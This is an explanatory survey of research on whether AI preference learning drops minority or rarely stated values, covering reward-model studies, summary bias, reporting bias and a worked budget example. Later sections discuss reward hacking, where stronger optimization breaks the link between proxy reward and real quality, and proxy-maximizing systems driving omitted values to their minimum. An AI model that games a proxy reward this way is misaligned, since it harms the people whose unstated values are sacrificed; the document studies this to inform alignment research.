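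Even a large variance may not help if the data contain few of the relevant choices. Many recommender systems, for example, predict missing ratings by looking for the pattern with the fewest dimensions that fits the ratings they have. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) shows that when a small group's tastes differ from the mainstream, this pattern can set every estimated rating of the group's favourite items to zero. The group's preferences are then dropped in the strict sense, partly because of the limit on dimensions. If enough majority users deliberately rate those items, the estimates are less likely to be zero.

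### How many dimensions do people's preferences need?

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, built reward models from 550,000 comparisons between responses. They subtracted the embedding of each rejected response from that of the chosen one, then ranked directions by how much these differences varied along them. They used each direction as a scoring rule and combined the rules to fit particular preferences, using a few examples.

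The direction with the most variance had the best overall accuracy, and most of the directions that did well on a particular quality were among the first 40 by variance. Some directions did well on qualities that a single trained score handled badly. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model, the single score agreed with people's judgments of humour 69 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for the tenth direction. Using five examples per quality to combine 100 directions raised average accuracy across five such qualities from 71 to 90 per cent. Much of that gain came from having many directions to choose from, since 100 random directions reached 85 per cent.

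Accuracy stopped improving after about 100 of the model's 2,048 directions. With only three examples, using fewer directions could work better, because a few choices are too little evidence for setting many weights. The researchers leave open whether the last directions contain noise or meaningful subtleties. That is the central question for weakly expressed values, and tests of humour and storytelling can't answer it. The ranking of directions also reflects how much the responses in the data differ, since the method doesn't record who made each choice. A value that people disagree about fiercely would rank low if the two responses they chose between seldom differed in it.

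*LoRe* (2025) does record who made each choice. It introduced a low-rank method of the kind described above and reported better predictions than earlier methods for both familiar and new users. However, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026, *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*) could not reproduce its accuracy figures, and LoRe's creators told them that a bug in the data preparation had affected the published numbers.

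Eldagla and colleagues split each person's weights into a part shared by everyone and a personal part:

$$w_u = \bar w + \delta_u$$

The model was fitted to 200 users from the Community Alignment dataset, who had made a median of 225 comparisons each, with $K$ ranging from 1 to 20. The new method predicted 67 per cent of held-out choices, compared with 64 per cent for an existing reward model and about 61 per cent for LoRe, which had almost memorized its training data. Setting $\delta_u$ to zero, which removes every personal term, changed the new method's accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The whole gain therefore came from a better shared score, and extra dimensions added nothing. On PRISM, a second dataset with many more people but far fewer comparisons from each, a person's own scores predicted their choices no better than a random stranger's did.

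The method can find personal preferences when they are strong. Among 60 simulated users with deliberately conflicting tastes, a user's own scores beat another user's by about 40 points. Planting an artificial preference in the PRISM data raised accuracy from 54 to 83 per cent. Real people's differences may be milder than these, or the embeddings may not represent them well.

Milder preferences take far more data to detect. Distinguishing someone with a 90-to-10 preference from someone indifferent takes about a dozen relevant comparisons, while a 55-to-45 preference takes nearly 800 (for a test at the 5 per cent level that detects the preference four times in five). Few people will ever answer that many questions on one topic, such as condolence letters. These datasets therefore seem to contain too little evidence about each person for the limit on dimensions to matter much.

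A developer usually chooses $K$ by adding dimensions until accuracy on held-out choices stops improving. For the simulated users, accuracy stopped improving at four dimensions, although the researchers had built the users' tastes from ten concepts. This procedure is biased against small groups. If a new dimension raised accuracy from 50 to 90 per cent for 1 per cent of users, average accuracy would rise by 0.4 percentage points. That is about as large as the random variation between training runs in the Community Alignment experiment, so a developer could easily dismiss it as noise. Measuring accuracy separately for small groups would avoid this, if the developer knew which groups to look for.

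Restrictions on the weights can also exclude people. In LoRe, each person's weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. With one dimension, everyone therefore has a weight of 1 and gets the same scores, so the model can't represent someone who dislikes what others like. On the simulated users, LoRe did no better than chance with one dimension and reached 89 per cent accuracy with two. The method of Eldagla and colleagues, which permits negative weights, reached 89 per cent with one.

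### Are people with unusual preferences served worse?

Personalized models do worse for people whose preferences are rare. *PAFO* compares several training methods, including the existing personalized methods GPO and P-RLHF, on the Personal-LLM and DSP datasets. It reports the percentage of choices each model predicts correctly for users with minority preferences and for those with majority preferences.

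| Method | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley-Terry training | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| GPO | 34.0 | 88.8 | 33.7 | 78.2 |
| P-RLHF | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| Reweighted training data | 73.3 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

A model that had lost the minority's preference without replacing it would be right about 50 per cent of the time. These models scored well below that, at 31 to 34 per cent. They were therefore applying the majority's preferences to people who wanted the opposite, as aggregation predicts.

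The better results in the lower rows also count against capacity as the main cause. PAFO trains a specialist model for each preference group and then distils the specialists into one model, which more than doubles minority accuracy on DSP. If a single model can learn both groups' preferences with better training, limited capacity probably wasn't why it missed the minority's. But the comparison doesn't vary model size, and PAFO still leaves a minority gap of 4 to 16 points, some of which could be due to capacity. Training PAFO models of several sizes would show whether the gap shrinks as capacity grows, and by how much.

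### How clearly the comparisons express a value

Training can't learn a value from comparisons in which the two responses express it equally. In the simplest reward model, where the score is a weighted sum $w^\top \phi(y)$ of a response's features, each comparison pushes the weights in the direction

$$\big(1 - \sigma(\Delta r)\big)\,\big(\phi(y_{\text{chosen}}) - \phi(y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

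where $\Delta r$ is the current score gap. If both letters name the dead person, the difference on that feature is zero, and the comparison teaches the model nothing about the custom, no matter how much the annotator cares about it.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found that this is common. They asked language models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, at many points during training, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, which comes first, quickly changed the models' stances. For instance, training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on chatbot conversations raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points.

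Training on two popular comparison datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, then had a much smaller effect. The chosen and rejected responses in these datasets often differ in style or tone but take similar stances. On abortion, training on UltraFeedback shifted no stance by more than 13 points under any of three methods. Exceptions included climate change, where one method, SimPO, raised support by 27 points.

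To test whether the data were responsible, the researchers generated 9,453 pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. When they labelled the supporting response as better, DPO raised the Llama model's support on immigration by 53 points and SimPO raised it by 15. PPO, which uses a separate reward model and a penalty for moving away from the starting model, left it unchanged. A wide value gap is therefore necessary for large changes with DPO, but it doesn't guarantee them with other methods.

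The model's stance before DPO also mattered. When the researchers reversed the labels, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposing immigration, a stance it had rarely taken before. A minority value that a model rarely expresses after fine-tuning may therefore need a stronger training signal than a familiar one. These effects don't depend on the model being small, so a study of capacity would have to vary model size while keeping the value gap fixed.

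Reward training can also leave a model with almost no trace of a particular quality. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used probes to test which of six qualities reward models represent. For UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, the probe identified helpful responses 74.5 per cent of the time but distinguished harmful from harmless responses only 54.5 per cent of the time. The same test on Llama-2-13B-Chat, a language model of the same size, gave 61.3 per cent for helpfulness and 78.1 per cent for harmlessness. A 2-billion-parameter reward model also scored exactly 54.5 per cent on harmlessness, which suggests that both probes found nothing useful and always gave the more common answer.

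A shortage of capacity is unlikely to explain why one value appears to vanish here while another grows stronger, since several reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored above 80 per cent on harmlessness. Training data with few clear contrasts in harmfulness is a more natural explanation. UltraRM may also have started from a different model than the chat model in the comparison, in which case its training might not have removed anything.

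Recording how strongly people prefer a response would add information that their choice alone doesn't give. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) trains reward models to score two responses further apart when the preference between them is stronger. The method needs only a rough ranking of comparisons by preference strength, and it can rank each annotator's comparisons separately, since some people answer faster or use stronger words than others.

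Three signs of preference strength were tested on MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations for each comparison. Using agreement between annotators improved reward model accuracy on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, by 3.0 points over standard training, and matched the standard result with about 30 per cent fewer comparisons. Using annotators' own ratings of whether their preference was slight or clear added 0.6 points, which could be chance. Using response time did not help; it was tried on the theory that people decide faster when they care more.

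The sign that worked best measures consensus, which puts minorities at a disadvantage. In the 80-to-20 example, everyone has a firm preference, but four randomly chosen annotators would all agree only 30 per cent of the time. If everyone preferred A just as firmly, they would all agree 66 per cent of the time. A model trained on agreement would therefore treat the divided question as one people care less about. A small group needs a reliable measure of how much each person cares, and people's own reports didn't clearly provide one in this experiment.

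### What the remedies cost

The 80-to-20 example shows the benefits and drawbacks of each remedy. The table gives the percentage of answers that match what a person's group usually prefers.

| Rule for answering | Majority | Minority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the higher-scoring answer | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Match the pooled proportions | 74 | 26 | 64 |
| Do as well as possible for the worst-off group | 50 | 50 | 50 |
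| Follow the person's own earlier choice | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Matching the proportions, as Xiao and colleagues propose, gives the minority some of the answers it prefers but gives the majority considerably fewer of theirs, and it lowers the overall match from 80 to 64 per cent. It makes most sense when a model should reflect the range of opinion, for example when it simulates a survey. It would be of little use to someone who wants help with a letter, because the model would choose at random among other people's customs.

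MaxMin-RLHF, one of the group-aware methods that *Hidden Consensus* lists, is designed to protect the worst-off group. If there are only two possible answers and the model doesn't know who is asking, the best such a rule can do is give each answer half the time. The result would be the same if the minority were 1 per cent of the population instead of 20, so 99 people would give up half of their preferred answers for the sake of one. Someone must also decide what counts as a group. Groups that are too broad hide small communities inside larger ones, and with groups that are too narrow, the rule may fit noise in a few people's choices.

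Reweighting the training data is a milder version of the same idea. On DSP it raised minority accuracy by 41 points and lowered majority accuracy by 2.4, a comparatively small loss. PAFO avoids nearly all of that loss, but the developer must know which preference group each training example belongs to.

Personalization does best in the table because one earlier choice on the same question reveals a person's group 90 per cent of the time. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that personalization can help people with minority preferences without making anyone else worse off, and cites gains of 15 to 30 per cent on LaMP, a benchmark of personalized tasks. Such gains don't always appear. When Eldagla and colleagues adapted their model to new users with five comparisons each, it predicted those users' choices 1.2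 points less accurately than the shared score did, and even 50 comparisons brought no improvement.

Gârbacea also acknowledges that personalization could trap people in filter bubbles, fix their values in place and make manipulation easier. She proposes *bounded* personalization, in which the model adapts only within safety rules that apply to everyone. This moves part of the aggregation problem to the choice of rules. If a community's custom conflicted with a universal rule, the model would still not follow the custom, but people could at least see the rule and argue about it.

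In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) keeps people's reward models separate until an answer has to be chosen. A language model proposes several answers, a jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Freedman notes that standard reward modelling also amounts to a vote. Earlier work proved that it implicitly ranks responses by Borda count, a rule that gives a response points for each rival it beats. With an explicit jury, a developer can inspect the votes and change the rule.

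A vote alone doesn't protect a minority. With two answers and a jury that mirrors the population, the majority's answer, A, wins every time. A random jury of five would pick B only if at least three of its members came from the minority, which would happen about 6 per cent of the time. To protect the minority better, the developer would have to give it more seats or use the votes of people with a stake in the question.

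Limited capacity becomes a problem again when the jury needs new members. To keep up with changing values efficiently, Freedman learns the shared dimensions once and then fits only a short list of weights for each newcomer, which may take as few as ten comparisons. If the original population included hardly anyone with the mourning custom, the shared dimensions may not represent it. People who joined the jury later could then supply any number of comparisons about the custom without their reward models ever representing it. The developer would have to relearn the dimensions from a broader group, which Freedman designed the method to avoid.

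## Is a rarely stated norm a weakly held one?

People can care a great deal about a norm they almost never put into words. Anyone writing a condolence letter knows not to mention money the dead person owed them, but few have written that rule down. A learner that ranked norms by how often people state them would put this one near the bottom.

Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, use the term *reporting bias* for the gap between how common something is and how often people write about it. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appeared nearly four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" about 15 times as often as "was on time". They trace part of this gap to the philosopher Paul Grice's conversational principle that speakers say as much as their listeners need and leave out what listeners already know.

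Information theory leads to the same advice. Telling people something gives them about 0.01 bits of information if they were already 99 per cent sure of it, and 6.6 bits if they gave it a 1 per cent chance. So a member of a small community has more reason to explain its mourning custom to an outsider than to explain the rule about debts.

But Gordon and Van Durme argue that people also mention what they value, even when it is unsurprising, so a report on a forest fire will cover the people killed but probably not the chipmunks. Writers also leave out different things in different genres, such as sports pages and encyclopedias. How often people mention a norm thus reflects both how much they care about it and how much they expect others to know it already. People probably write far more about a disputed norm than about one that everybody accepts, even if they care about both equally.

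### Two norms that are equally rare in text

Suppose explicit statements of the debt rule and of the mourning custom each appear in one document in ten million. Statements of the debt rule are rare because everyone accepts it, while the custom is rarely mentioned because few people hold it, and perhaps because they don't discuss it with outsiders.

A learner can pick up the debt rule from people's behaviour. If 2 per cent of condolence letters would mention a debt if there were no rule, one letter without such a mention gives only 0.03 bits of evidence for the rule, but a thousand give 29 bits. A model trained to predict text can therefore learn to leave debts out without ever reading that it should. People may follow the rule often enough to meet the frequency threshold for learning, even if they state it far too rarely to meet that threshold.

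The absence of a topic doesn't by itself show that a norm forbids it. Condolence letters rarely mention spark plugs either, but nobody would be offended by one that did. Stories and complaints help to distinguish forbidden topics from irrelevant ones. Gordon and Van Durme recommend looking for sentences in which an expectation fails, because "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. "He even asked the widow about the loan" similarly implies a norm against asking. *NORMCRAFT* (2026) includes a task of this kind, in which a model reads a story where one action follows a norm and another breaks it, then states the norm.

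Real reactions are often harder to interpret. *Reading the Room* (2026) treats norms as patterns of behaviour that a group maintains by sanctioning violations, and points out that the sanctions are often silence, avoidance or exclusion, which don't reveal which rule someone broke. *SCENE* (2026) tests whether models can learn from such signals by placing a model in a simulated group chat whose other members follow a hidden norm. For example, a group of friends might prefer to answer bad news with a joke, and the model would have to work this out from how the others behave and how they respond to its mistakes.

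The mourning custom leaves similar traces, but they are fewer and easier to misread. Suppose the training text includes 20 condolence letters from the community, 18 of which leave out the dead person's name, while only a tenth of other letters do. If the learner can tell which letters come from the community, they provide about 50 bits of evidence that its members leave out the name 90 per cent of the time rather than 10. If nothing identifies the community, the 18 letters look like any others that happen to leave out the name. And if members say nothing when an outsider uses the name, the learner has no written reaction to learn from. Not knowing who holds a minority norm can matter as much as having few examples of it.

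### Do models pick up what people leave unsaid?

Early language models only partly overcame reporting bias. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, compared how often people really do various things with how plausible BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 rated them. The models were closer to reality than raw word counts for some everyday actions, such as eating and blinking, but further from it for thinking and breathing. They exaggerated rare events such as dying even more than the text did. Shwartz and Choi also had models score sentences about failed expectations, such as "Yet, somehow she did not lose her appetite", to help them choose the likely outcome of an event. This usually made their choices worse, often because the models ignored the "not".

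Newer models do much better, at least on norms that most people share. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 cases, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. They had 555 Americans rate, from 0 to 9, how appropriate some of these were, and asked models to predict the average ratings. GPT-4.5's predictions explained 89 per cent of the variance in the averages and were closer to them than any participant's own ratings. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each beat at least 96 per cent of the participants.

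The comparison with individuals gives the models an unfair advantage, because the models predicted an average while the participants gave their own views. A participant who knew the average exactly but disagreed with it would count as inaccurate. The 89 per cent figure doesn't depend on that comparison, though, and is good evidence that a model can learn widely shared norms that people seldom write down. It covers only the American consensus, so we can't tell from it whether models learn the norms of small groups.

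The models also made some of the same mistakes. GPT-4.5 predicted a rating of 2.7 for reading in church, but the participants' average was 6.4, and two of the other three models also rated it too low. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the participants were thinking of hymns and scripture. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, so some errors probably come from something the models share, such as similar training text.

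More capacity may not fill such gaps. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, studied models that learn from images and their captions. People who write captions seldom mention where objects are relative to each other, what isn't in the picture, or what happened before or after. Only about 0.1 per cent of the captions in LAION, a huge collection of images from the web, described a spatial relation. Kamath and colleagues tested 32 versions of the model OpenCLIP, which differed in size and amount of training. Larger models and more data didn't improve reasoning about space or time, and barely improved the handling of negation. Adding captions translated from other languages didn't help overall either, presumably because speakers of those languages leave out the same things.

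People included the missing information far more often when asked for it. With the usual instructions, 2 in 100 captions used a negation and 2 in 100 referred to an earlier or later event. When the instructions asked for these things, 52 and 44 in 100 did. Some commercial models did far better than OpenCLIP on all four skills tested, but their developers haven't disclosed what data they used.

These are reasoning skills rather than values, and norms may be easier to learn because people's behaviour and stories show traces of them. Still, the study shows that a large model can lack something people rarely write down. Someone who tested only a small model might blame the same gap on its size.

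### What a model describes and what it does

Even a model that has learned a group's values may not show them in its answers. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked three open models with 32 to 72 billion parameters questions from the World Values Survey. They told each model to answer as a typical person from a given country, and recorded the probability it gave to each option. They also asked it to state the percentage of people there who would choose each option. On average, the two methods disagreed about the most likely answer on 37 per cent of questions.

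Meister and colleagues found in 2025 that models' written percentages match real opinion better than their answer probabilities do, and the results from Liu and colleagues help to explain why. On a scale from 0 (everyone gives the same answer) to 1 (an even split), the average entropy of real people's answers was 0.77. The models' written percentages were slightly too even, at 0.83 to 0.87, and their answer probabilities were far too concentrated, at 0.17 to 0.51. The two methods were about equally good at picking a country's most common answer, but the percentages did better overall because they gave more weight to the other answers.

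In this way, a value can be absent from a model's answers but available on request. Suppose a quarter of a country's people hold a minority view. Asked for percentages, a model might write 70 for the majority and 30 for the minority. Asked to answer as someone from that country, it might give the majority view a probability of 97 per cent. The minority view would then appear in about three of every 100 sampled answers, and never if the model always gave its most probable answer. Training that rewards high-scoring responses could concentrate a model's answers on the majority view in this way without erasing its information about the minority. Similarly, a model might describe the mourning custom accurately but put the name in every letter, because nothing in the request prompts it to apply the custom.

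The percentages a model writes can match a group's real opinions even when the model knows little about the group. When Liu and colleagues named no country in the prompt, Mongolia's answers were the second-closest match, among 66 countries and regions, to the percentages from one model, OLMo-3.1-32B, although its training data contained almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers are split almost evenly between the options, and the model's percentages were fairly even too. A model that knows nothing about a group can therefore seem to have kept the group's minority views because it spreads its percentages across the options.

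A model can also match a group's answers to each question separately but miss how those answers are correlated. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of making a model answer like a demographic group. Fine-tuning on text from the group gave a better match on individual questions, while describing the group in the prompt was slightly better at reproducing which answers go together. Neither method reproduced the human pattern of correlations. A model might have learned how common each of two customs is without learning that the same people follow both, and it would then have little basis for inferring one from the other.

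A model that has to make a single guess about each person can leave out even a common view. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had three models predict whether each of 340 Americans had agreed that vaccines are safe. About 26 per cent had chosen the neutral answer, but the models predicted it for 0, 1 and 5 per cent. A model could produce this result even if it had learned how common the neutral answer was. If everyone had a 26 per cent chance of being neutral and a 40 per cent chance of agreeing, "neutral" would never be the best guess for anyone.

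### Minority views in summaries

Models can also underrepresent minority views in the prompt. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, 18 models summarized opinions that Americans had written on ten public questions. A small judge model, trained on people's ratings of other summaries, scored how well each summary represented each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

The researchers identified minority opinions in two ways. They collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives, and asked the writers whether their view differed from that of most Americans. Opinions from people who said yes scored lower than the rest, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content. These scored about 0.03 lower on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. Across all ten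 questions, with 300 opinions each, the average gap for unusual opinions was 0.036, compared with 0.001 for opinions picked at random.

The groups of people selected by the two methods overlapped by less than 10 per cent. People who said they were in a minority often wrote something hesitant but ordinary, for instance that it was too early to judge the tariffs. The unusual opinions included one from someone who used AI to help brew kombucha.

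Neither definition quite describes a minority value. On tariffs, the software searched for unusual opinions among people who took the same side, so it could count someone on the popular side with an odd reason as a minority and would probably miss someone on the unpopular side with an ordinary reason. The judge model may also be less reliable on unusual opinions because it was trained on few of them, which could explain part of the gap.

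Model size made some difference to the overall quality of the summaries. In the Qwen3 family, the average score rose from 0.550 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 0.609 for the 32-billion-parameter one, though several models in between didn't follow the trend. The paper gives no separate trend for minority opinions, but the gap for unusual opinions was between 0.031 and 0.040 for every model, so size can't have changed it much.

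Summarizing compresses a text when the model is used, and the limit is the length of the summary rather than the capacity of the model's weights. A model that leaves an opinion out of a summary may still find it if someone asks. It can also copy a custom from a document in the prompt, even if its weights hold no trace of that custom. The similar gaps across models of very different sizes suggest a shared tendency to favour typical opinions, not a shortage of storage.

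### How to tell whether a value is gone

Before concluding that a model has dropped a value, researchers should check the model's behaviour, ask it directly, and probe its activations. For the mourning custom, the results might look like this:

| Follows it in letters | Describes it when asked | Probe finds it | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | The model knows the custom but doesn't apply it |
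| No | No | Yes | It has a trace of the custom that it can't use |
| Yes | No | Yes | It has learned the behaviour but can't describe it |
| No | No | No | It has dropped the custom or never learned it |

The third row seems less strange given the distinction in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) between explicit norms, which people can put into words, and implicit norms, which they follow but can't state precisely. If models learn some norms only from examples of behaviour, direct questions could miss those norms.

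Each test can mislead. A test of behaviour needs many sampled letters and several versions of the request. In Huang and Lee's study, the models' predictions on a second vaccine question matched people's real answers more closely when a more formal prompt put the person's political party first. Some of the requests should also be simple, because other norms could interfere and hide a custom that the model still holds.

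A direct question, such as whether a community avoids naming the dead, can give away the answer. Researchers should therefore also ask about invented customs. A model that accepts 80 per cent of the real customs and 70 per cent of the invented ones can barely tell them apart. Stating what people normally leave unsaid can also distort a test's results. *Reevaluating Bias Detection in Language Models* (Kohankhaki, Tian and colleagues, 2024) examined this problem in bias tests that state a person's race. Writers seldom mention a race that readers would assume anyway, so test sentences that do so are unusual.

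Probes need a baseline, as in the experiment with mythological names, and a linear probe can miss features that overlap.

Researchers would also have to run all three tests on the larger model that was compressed to make the small one. If the larger model fails them too, the value was missing before compression, as might happen with a custom that the people who follow it never write about.

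## Why might dropping one value be worse than blurring them all?

A model that only predicts text, and has dropped the mourning custom, writes letters the way most people do. The damage can be greater if training also rewards the model for something else. Suppose a developer trains it to write letters that readers rate as warm, and readers give higher ratings to letters that repeat the dead person's name. Training will make the model use the name in more and more sentences, because nothing in the objective counts against it.

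### Three services and one budget

A town's planning system divides a budget of 3 million between clinics, parks and a burial ground. Residents care equally about all three but seldom mention the burial ground. If $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are the amounts in millions, the true utility is

$$U = \ln x_1 + \ln x_2 + \ln x_3$$

A planner that maximizes $\sum_i w_i \ln x_i$, where $x_i is the money for service $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight, spends on each service in proportion to its weight. Doubling a service's money adds the same utility however much it already has, so an extra unit of money adds more utility when the service has less. The law guarantees the burial ground at least 10,000, which is 0.01 in the formula's units.

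| Planner's weights | Spending (millions) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 1.2, 1, 0.8 | 1.2, 1, 0.8 | −0.04 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1.495, 1.495, 0.01 | −3.80 |

Blurring the weights by up to 20 per cent causes almost no loss, while dropping the burial ground causes about 90 times as much. Shrinking every weight by the same fraction wouldn't change spending, which depends only on the ratios between the weights.

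The comparison is somewhat unfair, since setting a weight of 1 to zero is a bigger error than shifting two weights by 0.2. A blur with the same total squared error as the omission would have weights of 1.71, 1 and 0.29 and give a utility of −0.69. The loss from dropping is still more than five times as large, so a learner that only minimized squared error on the weights would not favor the less harmful mistake.

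### What happens to whatever the objective leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of this result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe the world by $L$ attributes, and people want more of each. Each attribute has a minimum level, and raising any attribute uses resources, which limits the possible combinations. An AI system receives a *proxy* objective that refers to fewer than $L$ attributes and optimizes it as far as it can.

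Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest level. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could score higher by lowering it a little and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, so the process would not yet have settled.

The final state need not be terrible, since the lowest level of an attribute may be tolerable. A second theorem gives conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. The omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and for every level of utility, the possible states that reach that level must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, the second condition means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns guarantee this condition if each attribute contributes separately to utility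 and to resource use, the benefit per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, and the resources needed for each further increase never approach zero. In the town, utility falls without limit as the guaranteed minimum for the burial ground approaches zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the proxy includes only the first two. True utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. The loss in this example is limited, though. Utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. A system that maximizes the first two equally ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the others, for a total of 14.1. The best possible total is 20. Reviewers at NeurIPS 2020, which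 accepted the paper, questioned how well its results apply to present-day systems.

One remedy in the paper is to make the system keep every omitted attribute at its current level. Any gain on the proxy is then a real gain, if the proxy assigns the named attributes the same value people do. But nobody has a complete list of what the system must leave alone.

Another remedy is to keep changing the proxy. At each step, a person names the attributes that would currently benefit most from extra resources, and replaces the proxy before the system has moved far. This works only if the system doesn't waste the resources it takes. If it might wreck an omitted attribute for a negligible gain, the best policy is to switch it off at once.

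Combining the remedies leads to the best possible state. Each proxy includes only two attributes, the one that would gain most from more resources and the one that would lose least from giving some up, and the system leaves everything else unchanged. If the town starts with 2 million for clinics and 0.5 million for each of the other services, the first proxy moves money from clinics to parks until both have 1.25 million. The second moves money from clinics to the burial ground until both have 0.875 million. Utility rises from −0.69 to −0.25 after the first step and to −0.04 after the second.

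However, the person choosing the proxies must know that the burial ground matters. If a small AI model supervised the planner and had dropped the same value, the town would be no better off.

### When dropping a value does little harm

The loss in the town depends on how much money the burial ground has left:

| Left for the burial ground (millions) | True utility |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | −3.80 |
| 0.1 | −1.56 |
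| 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 0.78 | −0.04 |

Dropping the burial ground would be about as harmless as the mild blur if a law guaranteed 780,000, or if a weak planner started from equal shares and stopped less than a quarter of the way to its own optimum. More than half of the total loss comes in the last tenth of the path from equal shares to that optimum.

Weak optimization can even help. If the burial ground began with 2 million and the other services with 0.5 million each, a planner that ignored the burial ground would first raise utility from −0.69 to 0, then lower it to −3.80. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar sequence in language models, where a high proxy reward goes with real quality early in training but stronger optimization breaks the link. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that for any number of bits of information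 about the true objective, however small, some proxy carrying that many bits improves on the present state if the system's capabilities are limited enough.

Spending on one good sometimes raises another too. If the gardeners who look after the parks also tend the burial ground, each million spent on parks might do as much for the burial ground as half a million spent on it directly. A planner that ignored the burial ground would then put 1.5 million into clinics and 1.5 million into parks, for a utility of 0.52, which is only 0.17 below the best possible 0.69. A comment on the online essay *On the fragility of values* gives the example of carbon dioxide, which the modern world produces in large quantities although nobody is trying to maximize it.

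The omission also matters less if residents care little about the burial ground. Dropping it causes a loss of about 0.17 if its true weight is 0.1, but less than 0.001 if the weight is 0.01. Dropping a weakly expressed value can therefore be disastrous, but it makes little difference if the value is also weakly held.

Finally, people may accept one good in place of another. If utility were the total amount spent, the planner could give the burial ground nothing without any loss. With square roots in place of logarithms, giving it nothing would lower utility from 3 to 2.55. Using logarithms implies that no amount of clinics and parks can make up for having no burial ground, which is plausible for only some values.

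Blurring isn't always safe, either. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the effect of optimizing hard for a proxy depends on how often the proxy is very wrong. If extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the true goal, further optimization makes things worse. A strong optimizer searches for the highest scores, so it will tend to find the cases where a blurred value is most mistaken. The town has no such cases, because its planner misjudges each service by a fixed, modest amount. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* concludes that when a very capable system maximizes a proxy, the result is catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical number of bits about the true objective. This holds whether the missing bits would have sharpened many values or restored one.

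### Is value fragile?

The idea predates the theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, imagined a mind that had almost all human values but lacked boredom, and so might replay a single highly optimized experience until the end of time. Another mind might value the feeling of making a discovery but not care whether it had discovered anything. Yudkowsky concluded that losing just one of several dimensions of value could make the future worthless, though not every loss would. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) treats the theorem as a formal counterpart of his argument.

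The essay *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) treats the value of civilization's whole future as a product of many factors, so one flaw could destroy most of it even in a world that everyone approves of. The town's utility has the same form, because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product. Measured by the product, the blurred planner keeps 96 per cent of the best possible value and the planner that drops the burial ground keeps about 2 per cent.

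Critics reply that these examples come from people trying to write down human values and leaving something out. They assume that a model that learns values from a vast number of examples is more likely to get many values slightly wrong than to miss one entirely. Their reply is strong if this holds for learners with limited capacity, but weak if those learners drop weakly expressed values, as conjectured.

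Critics also point out that the disaster requires an optimizer powerful enough to reshape the world before anyone can correct it. If people can keep changing AI systems and the rules around them, a value's absence may cause harm only until they restore it to the objective. That depends on how fast people notice the problem compared with how fast the systems gain influence. People may be slow to notice the loss of a custom that only a few practice and nobody writes about.

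*On the fragility of values* argues instead that a system maximizing a complete set of human values *plus* some alien goal could still produce a good world, so values are fairly robust once someone has spelled them all out, and the danger lies in defining them. The town example partly supports this. If the planner gives equal weight to all three services and a fourth project that nobody wants, each receives 0.75 million and true utility is −0.86. Adding a worthless goal therefore does less than a quarter of the damage of omitting a real one.

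### Would fewer dimensions make values easier to learn?

Compression may have a benefit that the theorem does not account for. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI systems can learn human values only because evolution limited human motivation to a small number of channels. A learner might be able to infer people's values from examples if ten independent dimensions drove their behaviour, but with a thousand it would need impossibly many examples.

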